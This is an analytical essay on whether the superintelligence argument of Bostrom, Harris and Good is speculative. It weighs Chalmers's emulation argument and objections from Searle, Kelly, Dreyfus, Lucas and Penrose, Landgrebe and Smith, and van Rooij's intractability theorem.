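# The superintelligence argument of Bostrom and Harris, and the case that it is speculative

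## What Bostrom and Harris argue

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), published while he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, examines how such a system might come about and whether people could control it. Two years later the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris made a similar case to a general audience in a TED talk. Both argue, with different degrees of confidence, that machines can in principle do all the cognitive work humans do, that continued progress in artificial intelligence (AI) will produce such machines, and that these machines will design successors far more intelligent than humans.

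Critics call this argument speculative. It has several steps, and the evidence can be strong for one and weak for the next, so the criticism is hard to assess unless critics specify which step they mean.

### Good's argument of 1965

The central idea is about half a century older than Bostrom's book. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the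 first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". This loop, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one, is usually called recursive self-improvement.

The first part of this is nearly true by definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that beats every human at *every* intellectual activity also beats every human at designing machines. Good compares the machine with single people, though, whereas large teams build computers, and a machine might outdo each engineer without outdoing the whole staff. That gap looks small, since the owners of one such machine could presumably run many copies of it.

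Whether better designers bring about an explosion depends on how much harder each improvement is than the one before, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If the difficulty rises faster than the designers' skill, each generation improves on its parent by less, and there is no explosion. Bostrom later called this resistance to improvement "recalcitrance" and built a growth equation around it. Good's passage also leaves open whether anyone will build the first machine. Elsewhere he thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, a forecast that Vernor Vinge quotes in the essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* and that turned out to be wrong.

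Good had been considering the idea for some years before 1965. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early writing on the subject, finds the explosion in a text of Good's from 1959, and quotes Turing in 1951 on machines that would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Good (1962) imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and then, for a little more money, "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. The explosion in this version starts from something like a gifted human mind, rather than from a machine that far surpasses everybody, as in the 1965 version. The first machine can therefore be less capable, but it has to achieve more from there.

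### Harris's talk of 2016

Harris (2016) gave his talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, at TEDSummit in June 2016. He begins by asking the audience to picture two doors. Behind the first, people permanently stop making progress in building intelligent machines. Harris says intelligence and automation are so valuable that only something on the scale of a nuclear war, a global pandemic or an asteroid impact could cause this. Behind the second, people keep improving their machines year after year. They eventually build machines smarter than themselves, those machines begin to improve themselves, and humanity risks Good's intelligence explosion.

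Anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible, "much less inevitable", must in Harris's view find a fault in one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Harris thinks this is hardly an assumption at all. Machines already outperform people at narrow tasks, and the human brain shows that mere atoms can give rise to general intelligence, the ability to think flexibly across many domains.
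2. People will keep improving their intelligent machines. They want cures for Alzheimer's and cancer, they want to understand economies and the climate, and intelligence is the resource that all of this draws on.
3. Humans do not stand on a peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it. Harris places a chicken, an ordinary person and the mathematician John von Neumann along one line, and finds it "overwhelmingly likely" that the line runs on a long way past von Neumann.

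Harris concludes from the first two assumptions that the rate of progress doesn't matter. He argues that progress need not be exponential or keep up with Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts on chips about every two years. "We just need to keep going," he says. (This fails if the gains shrink towards a limit below the human level.) He also calls it a "total non sequitur" when AI researchers reassure the public that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away, because nobody knows how long it will take to learn to build it safely. He borrows an analogy from the computer scientist Stuart Russell: if an alien civilisation announced that it would land in 50 years, people would do more than wait.

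Harris supports the third assumption with a calculation about speed. He imagines a machine no smarter than an average team of researchers at Stanford or MIT. Electronic circuits work about a million times faster than biochemical ones, he argues, so the machine should think a million times faster than its builders and do 20,000 years of human-level intellectual work in a week. The arithmetic is about right, since a million weeks is a little over 19,000 years, but the premise is less certain. Faster components make thinking proportionally faster only if a thought takes about as many successive steps in the machine as in the brain, and Harris gives no reason to expect that. A researcher who thinks a million times faster would also have to wait for cells to grow and for telescopes to collect light.

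While describing the second door in his talk, Harris asserts that machines smarter than us "will begin to improve themselves." This step isn't among the three assumptions that a doubter has to refute, and somebody could accept all three and still ask why it follows. Good's point about machine design supplies much of the missing reasoning, but Harris takes only the phrase "intelligence explosion" from him.

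Much of Harris's talk is about danger. He worries that very competent machines, though he expects no malice from them, could treat people as builders treat the ants on a construction site, and that companies and governments will race each other to build a superintelligence first. Whether a superintelligence would be dangerous is a further question that depends on its own premises about what goals it would have and who could control it.

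### Bostrom's book

Bostrom is much more guarded. In the preface to his book, he writes that it is "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough is near, or that anyone can predict precisely when one might come. He thinks superintelligent machines are "somewhat likely" to arrive this century but says that nobody knows for sure. He adds that many of the book's points are probably wrong. World economic growth sped up sharply with farming and again with industry, and some people extrapolate a third jump from this history, but Bostrom says that his case "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises".

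Bostrom defines superintelligence only by its results, leaving open how the system works and whether it has conscious experience. The chess program Deep Fritz doesn't qualify because it is smart only at chess. A chapter later, he raises the standard from "humans" to "the best current human minds" and concedes that the notion is "still quite vague".

*Machine Learning Futures 6* (2016), a critique of the book, objects to this vagueness and compares intelligence with precision in mechanical engineering. Engineers long ago began to make tools that could make other tools, and the later tools reached a precision beyond any human hand. That was a runaway process of a sort, but physical limits bounded it. Engineers can measure precision by the tolerance of the finished part, whereas Bostrom offers no comparable measure of intelligence, and the critique holds that he ends up combining different facets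 of it into worst cases. This objection does little to weaken the idea that a machine could outperform people at every kind of task, because anyone could check that task by task. It is a stronger objection to the intelligence explosion, because "each generation is smarter than the last by a growing amount" has no definite meaning until someone specifies what is being measured.

Human-level AI, which many people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a level below superintelligence. It can do every cognitive task that a capable human can do. Some people use weaker definitions. For example, Bostrom reports expert surveys about a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". A system could meet that definition and still be unable to do the work of a good research scientist.

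Bostrom examines five paths to superintelligence. One is artificial intelligence, meaning software that people write or train. Another is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. The other three start from people: biological enhancement (by genetic selection, for instance), brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. He thinks biological enhancement is clearly feasible, but slow and likely to yield only weak forms of superintelligence. He considers brain–computer interfaces unpromising, and expects networks and organisations mostly to help the other paths along. Having several paths raises the chance that at least one leads to superintelligence.

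On the AI path, the most important system for the argument is what Bostrom calls a seed AI, which can improve its own architecture. At first the improvements might come from trial and error or from the programmers' help. Later the system would understand its own workings well enough to engineer new algorithms for itself, and the improved version might design a still better one. "Under some conditions", he writes, this could go on long enough to produce an intelligence explosion. When the process takes off, the seed AI could still be worse than people at most things but have a particular talent for coding and AI research. Bostrom also warns of surprises, because attempts to build general intelligence might fail almost completely until the last missing component is in place.

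He then distinguishes three forms that a superintelligence could take.

A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At ten thousand times human speed, an emulated brain would read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. Bostrom observes that the physical world would seem nearly frozen to such a mind, which would therefore prefer to work with digital objects. The slowness of the physical world also limits what the speed is good for, and Harris leaves this limit out of his calculation.

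A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance vastly exceeds that of any present system. Bostrom imagines a planet with today's communication technology and a million times Earth's population, where 700,000 people of Newton's or Einstein's calibre would be alive at once. This form of superintelligence is the easiest to compare with experience. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, one commenter objected that the number of scientists has grown enormously since 1800 without anything like a proportional growth in major discoveries, and blamed the limited attention available within any field. Another, who had worked on graphene, thought it more likely that researchers do the easy experiments first. These are forum comments, and the first commenter's figures were his own count. But on either explanation,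 a million-fold increase in researchers would produce much less than a million-fold increase in results.

A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively far smarter. Bostrom compares the gap between it and humans to the gap between humans and elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees. Large animals such as whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, so the human advantage must come partly from how the brain is organised, and a different organisation might work better still. He admits that nobody has experience of minds smarter than the smartest humans.

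Bostrom treats the three forms as equivalent for practical purposes because any of them could in time build the other two. He is confident that machines have more room to improve than brains. *Superintelligence 5* summarises his reasons: digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons (Harris's figure was one million), hardware need not fit inside a skull, and people can copy and edit software at will.

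### The four claims

The argument consists of four claims. The *possibility claim* is that machines can in principle do every cognitive task humans do, and do it better. The *arrival claim* is that continued AI development will produce such machines. The *successor claim* is that these machines can design better AI systems without human researchers. The *explosion claim* is that AI designing AI makes capability rise very fast and very far.

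| Claim | What Harris rests it on | What Bostrom rests it on |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Intelligence is information processing; humans are not near the peak | The human brain exists and could serve as a template; digital hardware has advantages over neurons |
| Arrival | People will keep improving their machines, and the rate doesn't matter | Several separate paths lead there; somewhat likely this century |
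| Successor | Asserted, with no assumption of its own | Good's argument; the seed AI |
| Explosion | The speed of circuits; a "risk" | Recursive self-improvement, under some conditions; depends on recalcitrance |

Harris's first assumption, that brains are physical, supports only half of the possibility claim. It suggests that a machine could match brains, but the third assumption is needed to conclude that a machine could surpass them. The third assumption also partly supports the explosion claim, since capability can rise very far only if its upper limit is very high.

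The claims only partly depend on one another. If the possibility claim is false, the others are too, but a seed AI that was good at AI research and little else would make something like the successor claim true before anyone had built a human-level machine. Even if the explosion claim is false, superintelligence could still arrive through decades of ordinary engineering. Harris's picture of people who "just need to keep going" is compatible with this slower route.

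The two men differ most over the arrival claim. Harris says people will "inevitably" build superintelligence unless civilisation is destroyed, while Bostrom attaches probabilities. Bostrom thought the experts in his surveys were too confident, and that a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines still not existing by 2075, or even 2100, was too low. But he expects superintelligence to follow such machines sooner than the surveyed experts did. Evidence that the arrival date is highly uncertain would therefore count against Harris's tone but contradict little of what Bostrom says.

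### Three meanings of "speculative"

People who call the argument speculative may mean that superintelligence is impossible in principle. If so, they need to explain what brains do that no machine could.

They may instead mean that the argument is *unsupported by evidence*, because nobody has shown that the outcome will happen, even though nothing rules it out. This complaint can be fair to some of the argument's claims but not others. We could have evidence that machines can do much of human work and still know little about whether AI research would speed up without limit once machines did that research.

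Or they may mean that the argument is *uncertain in timing or speed*. Bostrom concedes this. He writes that the human brain, as a template to learn from, gives "strong support" to the view that machine intelligence is ultimately feasible, but doesn't let anyone predict when it will arrive, because the pace of discovery in brain science is hard to predict. Harris also concedes the uncertainty but says it makes no difference.

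Good's forecast shows how the meanings differ. He was wrong about timing, since the twentieth century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, but that does not affect his 1965 reasoning about what such a machine could do. Bostrom similarly argues that the failed predictions of the field's early optimists do not show that AI is impossible. He is right, but a claim with no date can never fail, so the fact that it has not failed is no evidence for it. The evidence has to come from things that people can check along the way, such as how much human work machines take over, whether they can do AI research, and whether progress speeds up when they do.

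## Whether a machine could match a human mind in principle

Brains think, and as far as biologists can tell, they are physical objects that obey the same laws as everything else. At least one arrangement of matter can therefore do everything a human mind does, and the question is whether people could build another. Philosophers call the view that minds are wholly physical *physicalism*, and Harris's first assumption is a version of it.

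Physicalism alone doesn't show that a machine could match a human mind. A stomach is a physical object, but a computer simulation of one digests nothing. Cognitive work differs from digestion because its products are information. If a simulated mathematician writes a valid proof, anyone can check it and use it. A simulation that reproduced a brain's output would therefore do the brain's cognitive work, even if it lacked other properties of the brain.

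### Chalmers's emulation and evolution arguments

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts this reasoning into numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He is a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. His emulation argument has three premises:

1. The human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts follow laws and interact in lawful ways.
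2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.

Emulating a brain, in this sense, means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. The second premise follows if computers can simulate physical processes to any desired accuracy, since a brain consists of such processes. Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries, and he allows that a disaster or a deliberate ban could stop people from using the capacity. Those qualifications matter for the arrival claim, but the possibility claim requires only that somebody could eventually emulate a brain.

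The argument requires that engineers know what each kind of neuron does and how the neurons connect. They could copy the rest without understanding how thought works.

The most direct way to resist the argument is to deny the first premise and hold that something nonphysical steers the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, the view that conscious experience is something beyond the physical. But the objection requires a stronger dualism, in which the nonphysical part also changes what the brain does, in a way no machine can reproduce. He sees little evidence for that, though he doesn't regard the question as settled. If the stronger dualism were true, neurons would sometimes fire without a sufficient physical cause, and nobody has recorded one doing so.

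His second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. This argument doesn't depend on brain scans. To strengthen it, he specifies in the first premise that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

The harder problem for the evolution argument is that we may have been lucky. Even if evolution produced intelligence on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who asked about it would live on such a planet. We can therefore infer little from our existence about how easy the process was, a difficulty that Bostrom also discusses in his book. Some evidence from other animals avoids this problem. Crows and octopuses developed problem-solving abilities separately from our ancestors, so at least part of the path was probably not a fluke, although neither animal developed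 abilities as advanced as mathematics. The evolution argument is good evidence that a blind process can produce a mind, but much weaker evidence about how much work engineers would need to do the same.

### Room above the human level

Neither argument by itself shows that a machine could exceed human intelligence. Chalmers points out that making a brain emulation more accurate eventually stops making it more intelligent. He therefore needs an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, because parents cannot produce a genius by doing the same thing better. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself in response to data, is probably extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. It is also the method behind today's leading AI systems.

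An opponent who denies that any method could surpass human intelligence would have to say that humans are as intelligent as a system can be, that there is no easy way to improve on systems like us, or that our ability to create intelligence stops at exactly our own level. Each would be a strange coincidence, because evolution built the human brain under constraints unrelated to the limits of thought, such as the width of the birth canal and the energy available from food.

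Bostrom lists advantages in hardware and software that a digital mind could have over a brain. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. Signals travel along nerves at 120 metres a second or less, while optical links between processors work at the speed of light, about 2.5 million times faster. People can hold only four or five items in working memory, but they can add as much memory to a computer as they can afford. In software, people could edit a digital mind and undo any change that made it worse. They could copy a trained expert in minutes, whereas raising and educating a human expert takes decades. The copies could share memories and goals, and could have special modules for work like programming, for which the human brain has no dedicated circuitry.

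The software advantages are more convincing than the hardware ones, because engineers already copy and edit trained AI systems every day. The hardware figures describe components, and a mind made of fast components could still think slowly or badly.

Narrow tasks also provide direct evidence. AlphaGo Zero, a program that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2017, learned the board game Go solely by playing against itself. It won 100 games to none against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. The best human players had been far from the limit of how well Go can be played. But much intellectual work lacks Go's fixed rules and unambiguous winner.

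The most dramatic argument that machines could surpass human minds is Harris's example of a machine doing 20,000 years of work in a week, which relies on speed alone. He imagines the machine as the equal of a whole research team, so these are years of a team's work, and the figure would be higher if he counted each researcher's years separately.

Harris's factor of a million depends on how many steps in a row a thought takes. At 200 firings a second, a judgement that takes a person half a second has room for only about 100 steps in a row. The brain manages with so few because billions of neurons can work at once. A chip that performs two billion steps a second and also needs 100 of them would finish in 50 billionths of a second, ten million times faster than the person. If the chip needs 100 million steps in a row because it has fewer parts working at once, it takes a twentieth of a second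 and is only ten times faster. Harris's factor assumes something near the first case. Waiting for experiments also limits progress. If it makes up one per cent of the team's work, a week yields no more than about two years of progress, however fast the machine thinks.

Harris's argument would still work with a much smaller speedup, though. A machine a thousand times faster than its builders would do 19 years of thinking in a week. Whether that puts it above the human level depends on the definition. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as separate, so he would not count a fast machine of average ability as above the human level, but Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence. The difference matters if there are problems that an average team could not solve however long it worked.

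### Searle and Kelly on the word "intelligence"

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Bostrom's book in *The New York Review of Books* in 2014, under the title "What Your Computer Can't Know". His best-known argument against machine minds is the Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules for shuffling the characters. The review relies more on a different argument, that computation is in the eye of the observer. According to the summary in COVE's *John R. Searle, “What Your Computer Can’t Know” (2014)*, Searle holds that when a computer adds 2 and 2 and puts out 4, the output is insignificant until a human interprets it. Preston traces how this reasoning works in Searle's writing, and with the review's conclusion added it goes roughly like this:

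1. Computation consists in manipulating symbols by their form, or syntax.
2. Nothing is a symbol because of its physics alone. Something becomes a symbol when an observer treats it as one.
3. So computation exists only relative to an observer.
4. Real intelligence and real motivation don't depend on any observer.
5. So computing cannot by itself give a machine either of them.

Searle concluded that Bostrom's superintelligent computers would have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*). He also concluded that people need not fear them rising up.

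One can dispute the second premise, since the pattern of causes inside a computer exists whether or not anyone observes it. The better reply is to accept Searle's whole argument and point out that Bostrom's definition concerns only performance. Chalmers likewise stipulates that, for his argument, intelligence is wholly a matter of behaviour. If a computer designs a drug that cures patients, the cure does not depend on how anyone interprets the computer's symbols. Searle may be right that "intelligence" is the wrong word for what the machine has, but then Bostrom needs only a different word, and the rest of his argument is unchanged.

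The same reply weakens Searle's reassurance about danger, because a chess program with no desire to win can still beat you. His objection still matters for other questions, such as whether an emulated person would feel anything, but the answer wouldn't change what computers can do. The dispute has gone on for several rounds, and in *What your computer still can't know*, Pietarinen tries to refute another philosopher's refutation of Searle.

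Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, argues in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. He thinks that intelligence consists of many kinds of thinking, that different minds have these in different proportions, and that no single scale can rank them. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but nobody concludes that squirrels are smarter than people.

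This is a good objection to Harris's line from chickens to von Neumann. Like the earlier complaint about vagueness, it is much weaker against Bostrom's definition, because people can apply that definition task by task.

Kelly can reply that no system will beat people at every task, because engineering trade-offs mean that a mind that gains in one respect loses in another. That may be true of any single design, but a machine could avoid much of the trade-off by passing each task to a suitable specialized program, just as one computer can run both a chess engine and a calculator. It would still need extra hardware and a way to decide which program to use.

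Chalmers goes further and reformulates the argument without the notion of intelligence. His version requires an ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of it, and a second ability that people care about and that increases with the first. He treats whether the second does increase as a substantive question for each ability. Many cognitive abilities are correlated in humans, which psychologists summarise with a general factor called *g*, but they need not be correlated in machines. A system could become far better than people at programming and remain poor at judging character. So Kelly's objection does not refute the possibility claim, but it gives a reason to doubt the explosion claim, since runaway improvement in one ability might not extend to others.

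### Dreyfus, Lucas and Penrose on rules and proofs

Other critics deny that computers could match human performance. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill rests on know-how, which people acquire through practice and through having a body, and which they can't write down as rules. A good driver, for example, doesn't consult a rule for when to brake. Dreyfus reasoned that computers could not have such skill because they work only by following explicit rules.

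He was largely right about the AI of his time, in which programmers tried to write down the facts and rules behind intelligent behaviour. But the premise about computers fails. In a neural network, a program loosely modelled on connected neurons, nobody writes the rules for recognising a face. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network gets the answers right, and its builders often can't say what rule it has learned, any more than the driver can. Chalmers notes that Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of roughly this kind. Dreyfus's objection therefore applies to one way of building AI.

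The argument from Gödel's theorem is about what any computer could prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a formal system (a set of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems) is consistent and rich enough for arithmetic, then there is a true statement that it can't prove. The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this against machines in 1961, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed a version of his own. Lucas's argument has these premises:

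1. Any computer that does mathematics is equivalent to some formal system.
2. For every such system, if it is consistent, there is a true statement that it cannot prove.
3. A human mathematician can see that this statement is true.
4. So the mathematician can do something that the computer can't, whichever computer it is.

The third premise is the weak one. The mathematician can see only that the statement is true *if* the system is consistent. She may have good reason to believe that a simple system is consistent. But she would have no way to check a system complicated enough to reproduce everything a mathematician can do, and experts do make mistakes about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic before Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it. A computer can also prove that if its own system is consistent, then the Gödel statement is true.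 So the argument doesn't identify anything that people can do and computers can't.

Critics of the computational view still use Lucas's and Penrose's arguments. Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) lists them among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer.

Chalmers has a second reply, which works even if Lucas and Penrose are right. The possibility claim is about machines, and a machine need not be an ordinary computer. Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that these processes are physical. If he is right, people could build a device that uses them. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, similarly classifies Penrose as denying that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could do what people do, but allowing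 that human thought may be computation of some other kind.

If Penrose is right, however, companies are spending their money on digital chips for machines that will never match a mathematician. The possibility claim would hold only for a sort of machine that nobody knows how to build, and the arrival claim would lose most of its support.

### Landgrebe and Smith on systems that nobody can model

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith dispute the second premise of the emulation argument in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). They argue that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. Such systems keep changing, depend on their surroundings and have no fixed set of variables, so equations that fit one today may not fit it tomorrow. They argue that nobody can model such a system mathematically well enough for a computer to reproduce what it does,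 and conclude that a machine equal to human intelligence is impossible.

They are probably right that nobody will predict in detail what a particular brain will do next year, but an emulation doesn't have to. Weather models can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next spring, yet they produce storms and fronts that behave like real ones. Chalmers asks only that an emulation reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Even two perfect copies of one person would soon diverge, because small differences in their surroundings would add up, and both would still be intelligent.

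A related argument has the same limit. In *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023) argue that under certain conditions, mathematical complexity could prevent scientists from ever explaining higher-level phenomena in terms of lower-level ones, even if physicalism is true. That would seriously constrain neuroscience but constrain engineering less, since people often build things they can't fully explain.

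The possibility claim doesn't depend on emulation, either. A machine that does cognitive work need not model a brain, just as aircraft designers didn't have to model a bird. Landgrebe and Smith reply that conversation and social life are themselves complex systems, so a machine trained on past examples will fail in new situations that don't resemble those examples. This is the strongest part of their case, but mathematics alone can't settle it, because it is a testable prediction about how trained systems handle unfamiliar situations.

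### The intractability theorem

Some writers have responded to complaints that "intelligence" is vague by looking for more precise terms. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, recommends computational complexity, the branch of computer science that measures how hard problems are. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. For an intractable problem, the time grows faster than that. If the work doubles with each extra bit of input, a 300-bit input requires more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

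Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the most ambitious use of these ideas against human-level AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw samples from a distribution D, which consists of situations paired with behaviours that humans might show in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her program can be no longer than some limit K. With a reasonable probability, she has to find a program A that satisfies this condition:

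Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of behaviours a human might show in that situation, and n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of blind guessing. If there are 100 possible behaviours and a human might show five of them, guessing works 5 per cent of the time. The program must beat guessing by the margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. This bar is deliberately very low. If doing slightly better than guessing is intractable, so is building something that behaves much like a person.

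The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast solution to Dr Ingenia's problem would also give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives random pairs, each made up of a string of bits and one further bit. The solver is promised that either some short and efficient program predicts the further bit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which is true.

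Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could treat the strings as situations and the further bits as behaviours, run her method on them, and test the resulting program on fresh pairs. If any of several attempts clearly beat a coin toss, she would know that she was in the first case. If none did, she would almost certainly be in the second. She would have solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have had the fast method. (Like most results of this kind, the conclusion relies on widely believed but unproven assumptions about which problems are hard.)

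Van Rooij and colleagues grant that cognition is a form of computation, so they accept that a human-like program exists in principle. But they deny that anyone could find it by learning from data in a realistic amount of time. They expect any AI system built in the next few decades to be a "decoy" that looks human-like until someone tests it rigorously. Their argument therefore bears more on whether a human-like machine will be built than on whether one is possible.

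Guerzhoy (2024) replies to the theorem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, arguing that the proof uses D in two senses. Where the original paper introduces the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D is any distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance might supply, and the paper's appendix requires the method to learn D whatever it is. But human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess moves follow the rules of chess, and natural images have regularities that random dots lack. A method could learn human behaviour quickly and still fail on the arbitrary distributions in the proof. The proof then establishes only that some functions are too hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

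Guerzhoy also argues that nothing in the mathematics is specific to human minds. If "human-like AI" were replaced with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs, the same proof would show that this task is intractable too, yet neural networks learned to do it in 2012.

This objection seems right, and it means the theorem fails as a proof about human-like AI. Someone might still repair the proof with a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour, but nobody has one. Another approach would be to find a part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable, though Guerzhoy warns that it would have to be an interesting part. For example, no program can learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but this has no bearing on whether programs can learn to reason. A repaired proof would also have to account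 for the built-in biases of learning methods, which make some of them very good at particular kinds of data. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-level cognition is feasible.

In his later taxonomy, Guerzhoy adds an argument from physicalism. If humans are the product of a physical process, and no physical process can tractably produce anything with human-level language, then either the standard assumptions about hard problems are false or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. This restates the evolution argument in terms of complexity theory and has the same weakness, because any surviving observers would find such an accident in their past, however unlikely it was. It also concerns a different process from the one in the theorem, since evolution had no samples of human behaviour to learn from.

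Even a repaired theorem would not cover machines that do cognitive work in ways unlike ours. AlphaGo Zero, for example, did not become strong by matching the distribution of human moves. A machine could do a scientist's job better than the scientist even if it failed to be human-like in most situations.

### Which objections would block the argument

| Objection | What fails if it is sound | What is left |
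|---|---|---|
| Something nonphysical steers the brain, and no machine can replace it | Both of Chalmers's arguments; the possibility claim for the tasks affected | Machines that surpass people at other tasks |
| Landgrebe and Smith: nobody can model complex systems | Emulation; also trained systems, if they can't cope with new situations | Narrow systems in stable settings |
| Lucas and Penrose: no algorithm matches human insight | Human-level AI on ordinary computers | Machines that use the brain's own physics |
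| Van Rooij and colleagues: learning human-like behaviour is intractable | The main current route to human-like AI | The possibility in principle; capable machines unlike humans |
| Dreyfus: skill doesn't consist of explicit rules | AI built from hand-written rules | Trained neural networks |
| Kelly: intelligence has no single scale | Harris's line from chickens to von Neumann | Comparison task by task |
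| Searle: computation is observer-relative | The claim that computers are literally intelligent | Everything the machine can do |

Only the first two objections could refute the claim that a machine could match a human mind in principle, and Landgrebe and Smith's does so only in its broadest form. Lucas and Penrose's would rule out a match by ordinary computers, which is the version of the claim that matters in practice because nearly everyone who works on AI uses them. Even if Dreyfus, Kelly and Searle are all right, their objections don't refute a version of the argument based on performance.

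The objections that could block the superintelligence argument are easier to assess than Searle's, because each implies that computers will keep failing at some kind of cognitive work, however much their builders improve them. Every task that computers learn to do well weakens these objections, although a critic can always point to the tasks that remain.

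## Whether steady progress must end in superintelligence

Even if a machine could in principle match a human mind, people might never build one. Harris argues that they will, on the single premise that people will keep improving their machines. However slow the improvement is, he argues, the machines will one day overtake us.

### Progress that never arrives

Suppose that machine ability starts at 0 and the human level is 3. Ability rises by 1 in the first year, by 1/2 in the second and by 1/4 in the third, and each later gain is half the one before. After n years it stands at

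1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2^(n−1) = 2 − 1/2^(n−1)

The machines improve every year for ever and never pass 2. Harris's premise is true in this example and his conclusion is false.

Shrinking gains can also add up to a total with no upper limit, as they do if they run 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. This total passes 3 in the eleventh year, but takes 227 years to pass 6 and more than 12,000 to pass 10. Machines that improved this way would overtake people fairly soon, but would take centuries to become *much* better than people, which the definition of superintelligence requires. So the outcome depends on how quickly the gains shrink, which Harris says we can ignore. He could repair the inference by adding that the yearly gain never falls below some fixed amount, however small, but that is a claim about the rate of progress and needs evidence.

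A defender of Harris can reply that human brains are already at 3, so no law of nature caps ability at 2. Any limit below the human level must come from a particular method, and researchers who reach it can try another, as they did when they replaced hand-written rules with neural networks. Carlini's *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* describes one possible future in which language models (the systems behind today's chatbots) reach a hard limit within a year or two, as support vector machines did. The field continued past the limit of that earlier machine-learning method.

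The blogger Scott Alexander gives an example from aviation in *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026). The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine, with a better one replacing each that reached its limits. The last generation reached about 3,500 km/h, and the record still stands there because nobody had enough reason to pay for another.

This example helps the defender only up to a point. The speed record for ordinary jet aircraft stopped rising even though faster flight was clearly possible, since the rocket-powered X-15 had flown about twice as fast in 1967. Similarly, the brain proves that some method reaches the human level, but not that people will find the method or pay for it. The incentives are much stronger for AI than for fast aircraft, so a lack of money is less likely to be the obstacle.

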